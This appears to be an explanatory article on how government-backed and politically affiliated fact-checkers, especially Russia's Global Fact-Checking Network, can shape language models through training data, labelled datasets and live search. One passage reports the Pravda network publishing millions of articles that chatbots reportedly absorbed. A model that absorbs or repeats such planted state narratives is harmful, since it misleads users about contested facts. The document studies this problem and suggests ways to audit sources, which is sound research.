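# Politically affiliated fact-checkers as sources for language models

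## What a fact-check is and how it reaches a language model

A fact-check is a published article that examines the evidence on a claim and gives a verdict, such as true, false or misleading. Journalists and nonprofits publish most fact-checks. Governments and political movements also publish them, and theirs range from accurate corrections to propaganda presented as fact-checking. A fact-checker is affiliated if a government, party or political movement with an interest in its verdicts owns, funds or directs it, and is also state-backed if that body is a government.

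Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of web text, and many also search the web while they answer. Fact-checks can reach them both ways. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research group at Duke University. The projects work in 116 countries and 70 languages.

### Claim, evidence, verdict

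In an invented example, the *Lesk Courier* reports that tap water in the town of Port Lesk contains more lead than the law allows. Lesk Facts, a site funded by the town council, responds with an article headed "Fact check: Does Port Lesk tap water contain illegal levels of lead?" The article restates the newspaper's claim, lists a year of readings from the treatment plant, all under the limit, and ends with the verdict "False". Lesk Facts is an affiliated fact-checker because the council that funds it also owns the waterworks. Its verdict could be wrong even if every reading is accurate, because lead usually gets into water from the pipes between the plant and the tap.

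A fact-check is supposed to rule on a claim and give enough of the evidence for a reader to retrace the ruling. A news report on a dispute over water safety can give a newspaper's finding and the council's reply without ruling on who is right. A government denial rules on the claim, but a spokesperson can say the water is safe without giving any evidence.

Two networks have turned that expectation into rules. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit, has independent assessors judge applicants against its code of principles, and the International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* rules out organisations whose editorial work a state, party or politician controls. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, or EFCSN, is a coalition of over 60 organisations that assesses its members in a similar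 way, under a code that European fact-checkers wrote in 2022. (The similarly named Global Fact-Checking Network, or GFCN, is a separate, Russian state-backed association.)

The EFCSN's *Code of Standards* defines fact-checking as testing the accuracy of public claims with an evidence-based method. Members must present the evidence that seems to support a claim as well as the evidence against it, and must use at least two sources for the central claim unless only one exists. The Lesk Facts article meets neither requirement. It is closer to a denial, although it has a table and is laid out like a fact-check.

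Membership of a network is at best a rough guide to whether a fact-checker has a political owner. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) uses survey responses from 141 organisations, or 77.5% of the network's signatories, which implies about 180 signatories in all. That is well under half of Ryan's 437 projects, so a fact-checker's absence from the network's list does not by itself suggest a political owner.

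### How a model takes in text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web, and what it learns ends up in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In retrieval, the system fetches web pages or documents while answering and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can use and cite them without any training.

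The difference between retrieval and pretraining matters when a verdict changes. In April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts repeating it, and in May 2021 it allowed them again. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use the case to show that the right verdict depends on the date. A retrieval system can pick up a corrected page as soon as the search index has it. But a verdict that a model absorbed in pretraining stays in the weights until someone retrains the model, and the model may have no record of who reached it.

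Lu and Setiawan also tested whether a model was relying on its memory. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, 2,554 claims that fact-checkers had already ruled on and asked whether each was true, supplying no evidence. Then they blanked out the names of people, places and organisations and asked again. The share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%. The blanking itself probably explains some of the drop, because it is hard to judge a claim that an unnamed country has developed a new vaccine. But a control model that could not have seen the outcomes moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that Qwen3-14B was using memory. The result is not evidence that it remembered fact-checks in particular, because it would have learned the same outcomes from ordinary news coverage.

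### Web crawls

The most obvious way for the Lesk Facts article to enter a model's pretraining data is through a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also build training sets from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The article is included if a crawler fetches it, or a copy on another site, and the developer's cleaning steps keep it.

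Site owners can use a small text file, robots.txt, to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files across several thousand news sites. Among sites that had one, 60.0% of the reputable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023.

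Independent fact-checkers seem to be more open than reputable news sites in general. In the International Fact-Checking Network survey, 62.8% said they did not block AI crawlers, 14.6% said they did, and 22.6% were not sure. Of those surveyed, 96.4% had no paywall on their fact-checks, and only 2.9% had signed an agreement with an AI company. The comparison is loose because the study of news sites inspected files, while the survey relied on what respondents knew. Neither study gives a figure for affiliated fact-checkers. Presumably, an outlet that exists to spread a government's verdicts has little reason to block crawlers.

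### ClaimReview and labelled datasets

Many fact-checks also carry their verdict in ClaimReview, a short block of code that the publisher adds to the page, so a program can collect the verdict without processing the article. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* sets out the format. The Lesk Facts version would have fields for the claim ("Port Lesk tap water contains more lead than the law allows"), whoever made it (the *Lesk Courier*), the fact-checker, and a rating. The rating has a text label, here "False", and can also have a number, such as 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

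ClaimReview dates from 2015 and belongs to Schema.org, an open set of standards for labelling web content, so anyone with a website can use it. Google was more selective about which fact-checks it highlighted in search results, and an algorithm made the decision in each case. Google required several marked-up pages, a corrections policy or a way to report errors, and citations to primary sources. It also excluded "political entities", giving campaigns, parties and elected officials as examples. The examples don't include ministries, councils or state-funded media, so it is unclear whether Lesk Facts would have qualified.

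Google has since dropped the highlighting. In June 2025 it announced that it would phase out ClaimReview displays in Search, along with six other types of markup, saying that they were not commonly used and that page rankings would not change (Google, 2025). That September it removed ClaimReview from the reports it gives site owners. Search results no longer show the claim and the conclusion beside the link. *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), a protest from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that the displays had received over 120 million views in the EU in six months of 2024.

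Google's announcement did not affect the use of ClaimReview markup outside Search. In August 2026, Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still documented one tool for adding the markup to a site and another for searching existing fact-checks. Data from the first tool goes to Data Commons, a public data collection. Fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles by July 2025, according to Poynter (2025), and some were already using the tags to supply chatbots.

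Researchers use the same tags to build labelled datasets, which pair each claim with a verdict treated as the correct answer. For *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) started with an older collection and added about 51,000 claims from the Data Commons feed. They kept the new claims only if the IFCN recognised the publisher or the Duke Reporters' Lab listed it, which left 43,938. After further filtering, the dataset had 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Fact-checkers word their verdicts in many ways, so the researchers mapped them onto five labels. For example, "pants on fire!" became False and "half-true" became Partly False/Misleading.

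That publisher filter determines whether verdicts from Lesk Facts enter a dataset. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 901 claims from ClaimReview entries of late 2025, after Google had ended the display. It includes only claims checked by IFCN signatories, which would exclude the council's site. A developer who used the unfiltered feed could end up with a dataset that lists "False" as the correct answer on Port Lesk's water. A model fine-tuned on that dataset would learn to give the council's answer. Even if the dataset were used only for testing, a model would score lower for disagreeing with the council, and developers tend to choose the models that score well.

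A good score on such a dataset is also weak evidence of where the model got its answers. He et al. had six models write fact-checks from memory and compared the evidence in them with the published articles. Each model seemed able to support between 17% and 29% of the newer claims from memory, often because older public information was enough to settle them.

### Live search

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether Port Lesk's tap water has too much lead in it. The system turns the question into a search query, gets back a list of pages, and passes text from some of them to the model, which writes an answer. If that text includes the Lesk Facts article, the model receives the council's verdict already in the form of an answer.

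Researchers ran into this problem when they built tests for automated fact-checking. Lu and Setiawan report that in earlier datasets such as MultiFC, the "evidence" supplied with a claim often came from the article that ruled on it, so a model could copy the ruling and appear to have checked the claim. In their own experiment, they removed evidence from fact-checking sites and varied only the dates of the pages allowed as evidence. On one benchmark, allowing pages published after the claim raised accuracy by 6.3 points, to 84.4%, and they attribute about half of that gain to hindsight itself. They found almost no difference on a second benchmark, which had few later pages. Retrieved text can therefore change a model's verdict even without fact-checks, but the experiment did not measure how much a fact-check adds when it is left in.

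### Lists of trusted and distrusted sites

A fact-check can also affect a model that never processes its text. Several organisations rate news sites for accuracy, and a developer can use the ratings to drop sites from a training set or rank them lower in search results. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sorted their news sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. On the page for *MBFC's Daily Vetted Fact Checks for 11/25/2026* (2026), Media Bias/Fact Check advertises more than 11,000 rated sources and an API that lets software query the ratings directly. It also selects and republishes fact-checks from IFCN signatories.

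A list like this could involve Lesk Facts in two ways. The list might rate Lesk Facts itself, and a low rating would keep its articles out. Or its compilers might lower a publisher's rating when fact-checkers judge its claims false. If they accepted the council's verdict, the *Lesk Courier* would get a lower rating, and a developer who filtered on the list might discard everything the newspaper had published, including its other reporting on the water. That second effect would be hard to detect from outside because the evidence would be missing text. It is also the most speculative of the four routes, because developers disclose little about which sites they exclude.

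### Why the form might matter

Fact-checks plausibly influence a model more than their number would suggest. Many retrieval systems rank text by its similarity to the question. Lu and Setiawan's system, for example, converts the claim and each piece of evidence into lists of numbers, compares them, and keeps the closest matches. A fact-check repeats the claim, often in its headline and in nearly the words a worried resident would type, so it matches better than a news report headed "Council disputes water findings." Its verdict also gives the model a short, ready answer, whereas the model would have to work one out from the news report.

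This is a hypothesis. Search engines also use signals such as a site's reputation, which could outweigh any advantage in wording. In training, the repetition might even work against the fact-checker. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false can lead the models to treat it as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a similar result, though the warnings did weaken the effect in that study. A model trained on the Lesk Facts article could in principle become more likely to state that the water is full of lead.

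The retrieval half of the idea is easy to test. Someone could rewrite the Lesk Facts article as an ordinary news report, with the same readings but without the claim in the headline or the verdict at the end. If the form matters, a search system should fetch the rewritten version less often, and a model given that version should repeat the council's conclusion less often.

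## Fact-checking outfits run or backed by governments

Lesk Facts is fictional, but many national governments run or fund similar fact-checkers. Some mostly warn people about fake job adverts and bogus cures. Others often rebut accusations against the state, and a few can attach legal consequences to their verdicts. Journalists and researchers have studied Russia's most closely.

### The Global Fact-Checking Network

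On 20 November 2024, at the Dialogue on Fakes 2.0 forum in Moscow, Russia's state news agency TASS and the non-profit ANO Dialog Regions signed a memorandum to create the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN). Vladimir Tabak, who runs both ANO Dialog Regions and its sister organization ANO Dialog, presented the plan. The fullest account from the Russian side is World Youth Festival's *Dialogue on Fakes 2.0 Forum Presented Concept of International Fact-Checking Association* (2024). Tabak's first aim was to unite fact-checkers "who share our views and values". His other aims were common standards, training, and tools for countering fakes.

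The GFCN's ties to the Russian state are documented. TASS, one of its three founders, is state-owned. Moscow's city technology department founded the second, ANO Dialog, in 2019, according to *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*, an article by the Italian fact-checker Facta that the European Digital Media Observatory republished. The third, the New Media School, is a training centre whose name some sources translate as New Media Workshop. Tabak called it "our" workshop at the forum, so it seems to be part of ANO Dialog's operation. Russia's foreign ministry supported the forum. The Russian Embassy in Nepal invited people to apply to the network in a notice headed *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking*, which gave an ANO Dialog Regions email address.

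The website opened on 8 April 2025, in English and Russian. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, announced it the next day as an answer to Western disinformation and "biased pseudo-fact-checking", according to TASS's *Russia-led fact-checking association launches platform to fight fake news*. She said more than 30 foreign journalists and investigators had joined or were working with it.

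In its *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024), GFCN asks members to be impartial, explain their methods and sources, and correct mistakes. But the code sets no minimum number of sources and, unlike the IFCN's code, does not exclude organisations whose editorial work a state controls. It also lists "harmonization of national interests" among its principles and countering "attempts to falsify history" among a fact-checker's tasks.

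Rosauro (2025), a reporter for the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa, found that the network's members must obey Russian law wherever they live and pay an annual fee of undisclosed size. Since March 2022, Russian law has made it a crime to spread what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces. A member who concluded that Russian troops had murdered civilians would have trouble publishing that finding without breaking the network's rules. This is an inference from the rules, as no such case is on record.

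Unlike the IFCN, which admits only organisations, the GFCN also admits individuals. Rosauro found a Venezuelan vice-minister among the members, along with two Brazilian commentators who have worked with bodies under EU sanctions. Another member is Tim Anderson, an Australian academic who has called the 2022 massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha a fraud. Although Anderson is listed as a member, McManagan, in *The 'fact check' network waging a war on truth*, found no article under his name on the site. The corporate participants include African Initiative, a Russian news agency. Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* that the French government's foreign-interference unit considers the agency the main vehicle for Russian disinformation in Africa.

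Published counts of the GFCN's members vary. McManagan found 26 listed experts in the months after the launch, and Rosauro later counted 73 members. In August 2025 ANO Dialog Regions reported over 95 experts from 47 countries, in TASS's *Global Fact-Checking Network publishes over 100 free training resources*. The most recent figure, 108 experts from 53 countries, comes from a March 2026 presentation in New Delhi, described in World Peoples Assembly's *Global Fact-Checking Network presented its Development Plans* (2026). The presentation also included claims of more than 70 joint investigations and 8,500 people trained in 2025. In September 2026 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported in a headline that a forum had gathered 2,000 fact-checkers from 80 countries. The article, Тихонова (2026), *Форум «Диалог о фейках 4.0» собрал 2 тыс. фактчекеров из 80 стран*, refers to "participants and fact-checkers".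 The 2,000 is an attendance figure, and the GFCN was only a partner in the event.

For a model developer, the amount of text the GFCN publishes matters more than its number of members, and it has published very little. Rosauro counted 60 items on its site by 22 August 2025, of which only 19 were in the fact-checking category and another 20 were about the GFCN's own initiatives. A developer's training set could easily contain none of this text.

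State media circulate the material more widely. In November 2026, for example, the GFCN complained that Google, citing export restrictions and sanctions, had blocked its account the day before. TASS reported the complaint, and the state broadcaster's site Vesti repeated it in Миронов (2026), *Международные фактчекеры объявили, что Google незаконно заблокировал их аккаунт*. The article also mentions that the GFCN had asked the United Nations to check the information on the memorial in Bucha. The GFCN says that it is under no sanctions, which may be true even though the EU and the United States have sanctioned ANO Dialog. The complaint concerns an account in Google's services, so it doesn't show that Google has removed the GFCN's pages from search results.

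### The check on NRK and ChatGPT

One of the GFCN's first checks was about language models. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, had reported that ChatGPT advances Russian interests. On 7 April 2025, a day before its site officially opened, the network published a reply titled "Is ChatGPT Prone to Russian Propaganda?" The author was Sonja van den Ende, a Dutch journalist who lives in Russia and has accompanied Russian troops in Ukraine.

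The article makes a claim that can be checked, but most of its evidence is about something else. *Fact check* (2025), by the German international broadcaster DW, found that van den Ende used most of the space to defend TASS and attack NRK. An encyclopedia entry on the *Global Fact-Checking Network* quotes two of the points in TASS's favour, that it has more than 1,700 employees and an office aboard the International Space Station, but even if true, neither is evidence about ChatGPT's answers.

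The verdict, which DW quotes, comes in the last paragraph. Van den Ende objects there that saying a chatbot "prefers" some sources treats a program as a person. That is a fair point about language, but NRK's claim doesn't depend on the word. ChatGPT could repeat Russian state claims often, or cite TASS where better sources exist, without preferring anything in the human sense.

Rosauro notes that van den Ende's article does not tell readers that NRK relied on an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. DW says, slightly more mildly, that the article "barely mentions" such investigations. NewsGuard's findings had been public for a month. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported on 7 March that NewsGuard had found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, published 3.6 million articles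 in 2024. NewsGuard concluded that leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, had absorbed many of them.

There was a reasonable case to make against NRK. Researchers still disagree about whether such results come from deliberate flooding or from a shortage of good pages on obscure claims. A serious fact-checker could have asked which questions NewsGuard used, how often each chatbot repeated a falsehood, and how often it mentioned one in order to correct it. Van den Ende could also have questioned ChatGPT directly. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* describes how a journalist from the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* did this. When asked about Estonians accused of spreading Kremlin narratives or of treason, ChatGPT repeatedly cited TASS. This shows which source ChatGPT cited, but someone would still have to check whether its answers were wrong.

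### Other GFCN checks, and its defence

Several other articles have simpler faults. One, on Romania's elections, says the 2024 Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey, found that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees and only 13% favoured Ukraine's EU candidacy. DW looked up the survey and found much higher support. Another rebuts a story in *The Sun* about a fire in a limousine said to be from Vladimir Putin's motorcade. According to Rosauro, the rebuttal disputes an assassination attempt that the newspaper never alleged.

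In a third case, the GFCN sided with Donald Trump over his claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had 4% support in Ukraine. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita had cited a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology to show that the claim was false. The GFCN dismissed the poll because the institute had conducted it by telephone, and offered no other survey. Doubts about wartime telephone polling are legitimate, but they aren't evidence for the 4% figure.

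Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group, examined 39 GFCN articles in June 2025 and found that at least 15 mainly promoted the network and its members, as Nilsson-Julien reports. The group also singled out an article by Christelle Néant, a French-born Russian citizen, which called the seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol "legal" without mentioning the occupation. The article ends with a note that the material reflects the author's personal position, although the GFCN's code requires fact-checkers to keep personal opinions out of what they publish.

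The network rejects these accusations as politically motivated and says its mission is purely journalistic, according to Anastasovska in *Imitation or disinformation*. Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and GFCN member, told Rosauro that propaganda starts from a conclusion and collects support for it, whereas the GFCN starts from a question. He also challenged critics to name particular publications and say what in them is untrue.

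That is a fair demand, and the Eurobarometer article meets it. Readers can open the survey and compare the numbers, which matters because some of the critics have their own interests. The German government funds DW, the EU co-funds the European Digital Media Observatory, and Lupa belongs to the IFCN, which the GFCN attacks as a rival. A German affiliation, like a Russian one, is a reason to check the evidence behind a verdict, and in this case the evidence holds up.

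However, none of these reviews estimates how many of the GFCN's verdicts are wrong. The critics chose articles that looked bad, which is sensible for exposing a propaganda outlet but makes the sample a poor basis for estimating an error rate. The network may well publish some accurate corrections.

### War on Fakes, Lapsha Media and Cardiff's five tactics

ANO Dialog was already behind War on Fakes, a website and Telegram channel that looked like an independent debunking service. It appeared the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023, partly for running the site. Lapsha Media, a second ANO Dialog project, calls itself a fact-checking agency. (*Lapsha* means noodles, and to hang noodles on someone's ears is Russian slang for fooling them.) The agency is also a member of the GFCN, so ANO Dialog is effectively both an organiser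 and a member of the network.

Researchers at Cardiff University have tried to sort this activity into types. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* lists five tactics by which Russia and its proxies have used fact-checking during the war:

- *Mimicry and legitimation* means copying the language, format and methods of real fact-checks. The example is FakeCheck, a debunking site from a Russian state media outlet.
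- *Deceptive presentation* means setting up an apparently independent organisation and hiding who is behind it, as with War on Fakes.
- *Flooding* means overwhelming fact-checkers with material. A campaign called Operation Overload sent mass emails and fake videos to newsrooms and fact-checkers in order to waste their time.
- *Blending* means mixing accurate information with false narratives. Before the 2024 US election, a campaign called "Good Ole USA" combined real worries about inflation with messages against aid to Ukraine.
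- *Targeting* means discrediting and harassing real investigators. Russia declared the investigative group Bellingcat a "foreign agent" in 2021 and has run smear campaigns against it.

The list describes strategy, so someone inspecting training data would need to adapt it. Mimicry and deceptive presentation produce articles that look like fact-checks, which a text classifier might find. Flooding wears out the people who would otherwise publish corrections, so part of its effect on a model would come from corrections that were never published. Blending is probably the hardest to filter, because a program that tests sentences one at a time could pass most of the article.

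The GFCN is a good example of mimicry but a rather poor one of deceptive presentation. Its abbreviation differs from the IFCN's by one letter, but its founders are publicly known and a foreign ministry spokeswoman introduced it to the press. A developer can look up who owns it in minutes, but a language model that receives only two paragraphs of text from the site may have no indication of the owner.

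Stephen Hutchings, a professor of Russian studies at the University of Manchester, told Rosauro that much of the network's output rebuts Western accusations instead of promoting good news about Russia. If so, its pages are most likely to turn up when a user asks about an accusation against Russia.

### How other governments do it

Other governments' outfits differ from the GFCN, and from one another, in what they check and what happens after a verdict. The table covers eight of them and the rest of China's official rebuttal work. The fourth column shows whether each body is in a position to contradict the government behind it. It is harder to establish whether a body has ever done so, because few outsiders have gone through the archives.

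| Outfit | Who runs it | What it checks | Could it rule against its own government? | Documented errors or disputes | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piyao and state-media fact-checks, China | The internet regulator and the state news agency Xinhua run Piyao; ministries and state media publish their own | Domestic rumours; foreign criticism of China | Very unlikely, since official sources supply the answers | Denials of abuses in Xinjiang; police treated early COVID-19 warnings as rumours | Corrections of health and food-safety scares |
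| PIB Fact Check, India | Press Information Bureau, the central government's publicity office | Claims about the central government | Unlikely, since it consults the ministry concerned | Called a genuine intelligence-service job notice fake | Exposes bogus jobs, schemes and websites |
| Center for Countering Disinformation, Turkey | The president's communications directorate | Claims about the state, disasters and foreign policy | Unlikely, given who runs it | Critics object to official denials presented as checks | Rebutted rumours after the 2023 earthquakes |
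| Factually, Singapore | The ministry responsible for public communication | Claims about policy and public bodies | No, it publishes the government's position | Early correction orders went to opposition politicians | Quick answers to health rumours |
| Sebenarnya.my, Malaysia | The communications regulator | Viral messages, often about public agencies | Unlikely, since agencies supply many of the answers | Critics object to its reliance on agency denials | Scam and health warnings |
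| Anti-Fake News Center, Thailand | The digital economy ministry | Health, disasters, finance and government policy | Unlikely, since it asks the agency concerned | The same ministry pursues computer-crime cases | Warnings about false cures and loan scams |
| EUvsDisinfo, EU | The EU's diplomatic service | Pro-Kremlin claims | Outside its remit | Wrongly listed articles from three Dutch outlets in 2018 | A large, searchable archive of cases |
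| Center for Countering Disinformation, Ukraine | The National Security and Defense Council | Mainly Russian claims | Outside its main remit | A 2022 list put foreign critics beside propagandists | Warnings about forged videos and documents |

China's government publishes fact-checks for both domestic and foreign audiences. The domestic platform Piyao, whose name means "refuting rumours", opened in August 2018 and collects rebuttals from ministries, local authorities and state media. Many deal with everyday matters such as food safety, where officials have little reason to mislead. The state news agency Xinhua took on a far more contentious subject for foreign audiences in February 2021, when it published a "fact check" of what it called lies about Xinjiang and denied that China was abusing the region's Uyghurs. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of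 Uyghurs and other Muslims there might amount to crimes against humanity.

The Wuhan police, not Piyao, made the best-known Chinese error. In January 2020 they reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning colleagues about a SARS-like illness. Later that month China's Supreme People's Court published a commentary suggesting that the public might have been better off believing the "rumour", and in March the police withdrew the reprimand. Official verdicts can therefore be reversed in China, though this reversal took a public outcry after Li died of COVID-19.

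India's case went furthest in the courts. PIB Fact Check began in 2019 as a service for rebutting false claims about the central government, and much of its work is useful. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, it identified old and unrelated footage that people were sharing as scenes from the conflict. It has also made mistakes, such as labelling a genuine Intelligence Bureau recruitment notice fake in December 2020.

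In April 2023 the Indian government amended its internet rules so that it could name an official fact-check unit. If the unit marked a post about the central government's business as false or misleading, a platform that kept the post online would risk losing its legal protection for what users publish. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule, and two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed on the case in January 2024. In March the government named the Press Information Bureau's unit, PIB Fact Check, as the official one, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. In September 2024 a third High Court judge found the rule unconstitutional, partly because "fake, false or misleading" was too vague, and the court struck it down. PIB Fact Check could still publish, but without the rule's power over platforms.

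Singapore's government has published official answers to rumours on its website Factually since 2012. Under a 2019 law, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, a minister can order whoever made a false statement to display a correction notice, which usually links to a Factually page. The original post can normally stay up. Opposition politicians were among the first people to receive such orders. Other orders were more routine, such as one in January 2020 to correct a forum post that falsely reported a death in Singapore from the new coronavirus. Recipients can appeal to the courts, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal set out how judges should test an order, including whether the post makes the statement that the minister attributes to it.

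When one of these orders requires an opposition party to display the government's notice on its page, a crawler collecting training data may save the notice along with the rest of the page. Anyone counting how many separate sites agree with the minister would then mistakenly include the party's.

Like PIB Fact Check, the fact-checkers of Turkey, Malaysia and Thailand often get their answers from the agency that a claim concerns. For some claims that agency is the best source available. A Thai bank regulator knows whether it has licensed a lender, and after the February 2023 earthquakes Turkish officials were well placed to deny a rumour that a dam in Hatay province had burst. The method is weak when the agency itself is accused of wrongdoing. Criminal law can also discourage people from disputing a fact-checker's verdict. A Turkish law of October 2022 allows up to three years in prison for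 publicly spreading certain kinds of false information, and Thailand's digital ministry can file complaints under the country's computer-crime law.

In January 2025, Malaysia's communications regulator launched Aifa, an AI chatbot that answers questions about whether a claim is true and supports the government's fact-checking portal, Sebenarnya.my. Aifa's users at least know that the answers come from the government, but users of a commercial chatbot won't know this if it retrieves a Sebenarnya.my page and drops the attribution.

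The EU and Ukraine focus their fact-checking on an adversary. EUvsDisinfo, which the EU's diplomatic service started in 2015, collects pro-Kremlin claims and publishes a rebuttal of each, with links to the original. Its archive is valuable to researchers because they can retrace the work. But it doesn't check the EU's own institutions, so it would mislead anyone who used it as a general record of who spreads falsehoods. In early 2018 it had to withdraw entries that accused three Dutch outlets of spreading disinformation, after the outlets went to court. The Dutch parliament called for the project to close.

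Ukraine set up its centre in 2021, the year before the full-scale invasion. The centre has a strong incentive to expose Russian forgeries, and its staff know the material well, but it also has an incentive to treat criticism of Ukraine as Russian work. In July 2022 it published a list of people it accused of promoting narratives in line with Russian propaganda, including the American senator Rand Paul and the political scientist John Mearsheimer. Mearsheimer argues that NATO's expansion provoked the war. Many scholars reject this view, but it is an interpretation of events, and a fact-check can't settle it as it can settle whether a video is forged.

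All of these bodies are state-backed, but it would be a mistake to give them the same score for that reason. Their records differ somewhat, though no published audit has compared them on a common sample of verdicts. The GFCN has misreported a public survey, and Xinhua's "fact check" on Xinjiang denied abuses that the UN's human rights office later documented. EUvsDisinfo has fewer known errors, and it withdrew the Dutch entries. PIB Fact Check seems dependable when it checks whether government job adverts are real, despite its error in 2020, but much less dependable when it checks critical news reports.

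## How to judge whether a fact-checker is independent

Most fact-checkers have never been studied, so a developer will often have to judge one from scratch. Seven things are worth recording, with a date beside each, because owners and laws change.

1. Who owns it, according to a company or charity register as well as its own website. If a foundation owns it, find out who controls the foundation.
2. Who pays for it, and what share of the budget each payer provides. Contracts and advertising count as well as grants.
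3. Who appoints the editors, and who can dismiss them.
4. What power the fact-checker or its sponsor has over other people's speech. A minister may be able to order corrections or start prosecutions. Private arrangements count too: Meta, for example, has reduced the reach of posts that its fact-checking partners rated false.
5. Whether it publishes its method and follows it. Take ten articles and try to retrace the verdicts.
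6. How it corrects mistakes. Older copies in a web archive can reveal changes that it made without telling readers.
7. How often it rules against its sponsor.

A fact-checker's ownership, funding and appointments show who could put pressure on its editors. Its articles and corrections are better evidence of whether anyone does. Legal power matters partly because it can hide errors. If critics risk prosecution, perhaps nobody will publish evidence that a verdict is wrong.

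### Counting verdicts against the sponsor

The share of verdicts that go against a sponsor is calculated only from articles on claims in which the sponsor has a stake. It is the number of unfavourable verdicts in those articles divided by the number of those articles. A verdict can be unfavourable because it rejects something the sponsor said or upholds something a critic said.

Suppose that Lesk Facts, the invented site funded by Port Lesk's council, has published 200 articles. Of these, 150 are about phone scams and miracle diets, and 50 are about the council. Two of the 50 go against the council, so the share is 2/50, or 4%. Dividing by all 200 would give 1%, but that figure depends mostly on how many articles the site publishes on other subjects.

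Although 4% looks damning, an honest fact-checker could produce it. Leaving aside cases where the site wrongly rules against the council, the share is the product of two numbers:

share against sponsor = (share of claims on which the sponsor is wrong) × (share of those on which the fact-checker admits it)

If the council was wrong on two of the 50 claims and the site admitted both, the site reported errors in 4% × 100% = 4% of the claims. If the council was wrong on ten and the site admitted two, the figure is 20% × 20%, which is also 4%. The second factor, the share of the council's errors that the site admitted, measures independence. To tell the two cases apart, people with no tie to the council would have to recheck the claims, preferably without seeing the site's verdicts.

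The share of unfavourable verdicts is also unreliable when it is based on few articles. If only three articles concern the council and none goes against it, the share is 0%, but a site that ruled against its sponsor 63% of the time would still produce three favourable verdicts in a row about one time in twenty. For 50 favourable verdicts in a row to be equally likely, the site would have to rule against its sponsor only about 6% of the time.

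Lesk Facts may also avoid checking claims that would embarrass the council, such as one about lead in the pipes. To test this against an outside source, someone could list every allegation against the council in a year of the *Lesk Courier* and note which ones the site checked.

### The IFCN code

Signatories to the International Fact-Checking Network's code commit to non-partisanship and fairness, transparency about sources, transparency about funding and organisation, a published methodology, and open corrections. The network divides these five commitments into 31 criteria. For instance, signatories must name every source that provides 5% or more of their revenue. They must apply the same standard of evidence whoever made the claim, and they may not concentrate unduly on one side. They may take state money if the assessor finds "clear and unambiguous separation of editorial control" from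 the state.

An assessor who knows the country's media reviews each application, and the network's advisory board then checks the assessment for consistency. According to Poynter's *As threats grow fact checkers double down on standards IFCN report finds* (2025), the network reviewed 226 applications in 2024, 165 of them renewals, and certified 116. After five renewals, a signatory renews every two years.

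The code mainly tests procedure. None of its criteria sets a maximum error rate, so a signatory could follow every rule and still misjudge a difficult subject. The code is also stricter about political control than about financial dependence on a company. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2025, Meta's fact-checking programme provided an average of 34.3% of revenue, and grants provided 46.2%. A fact-checker that gets a third of its income from Meta can pass the assessment, but its verdicts on claims about Meta need the same care as a ministry's verdicts on claims about itself.

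The network has interests of its own. It gave grants or other support to 53.3% of the organisations that answered that survey question, so it helps to fund many of the fact-checkers it certifies. Its parent, the Poynter Institute, also owns PolitiFact, one of the best-known American fact-checkers. The IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement* lists the network's income and expenses, so outsiders can examine at least some of these ties.

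### State Media Monitor's categories

State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, classifies state and public media by how much control a government has over them. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* uses three factors:

- *Funding*: direct state support makes up at least half of the annual budget.
- *Ownership and governance*: the government owns a majority, or appoints most of the board on political grounds.
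- *Editorial control*: journalists cannot make editorial decisions independently. This factor has no numerical threshold.

The combinations give seven models. In state-controlled media, the government controls funding, governance and editorial decisions. In captured public media, it controls governance and editorial decisions but doesn't provide most of the money. In captured private media, it controls editorial decisions without formally owning the outlet. The other four models have editorial independence, and they differ in whether the government controls both funding and governance, funding only, governance only, or neither.

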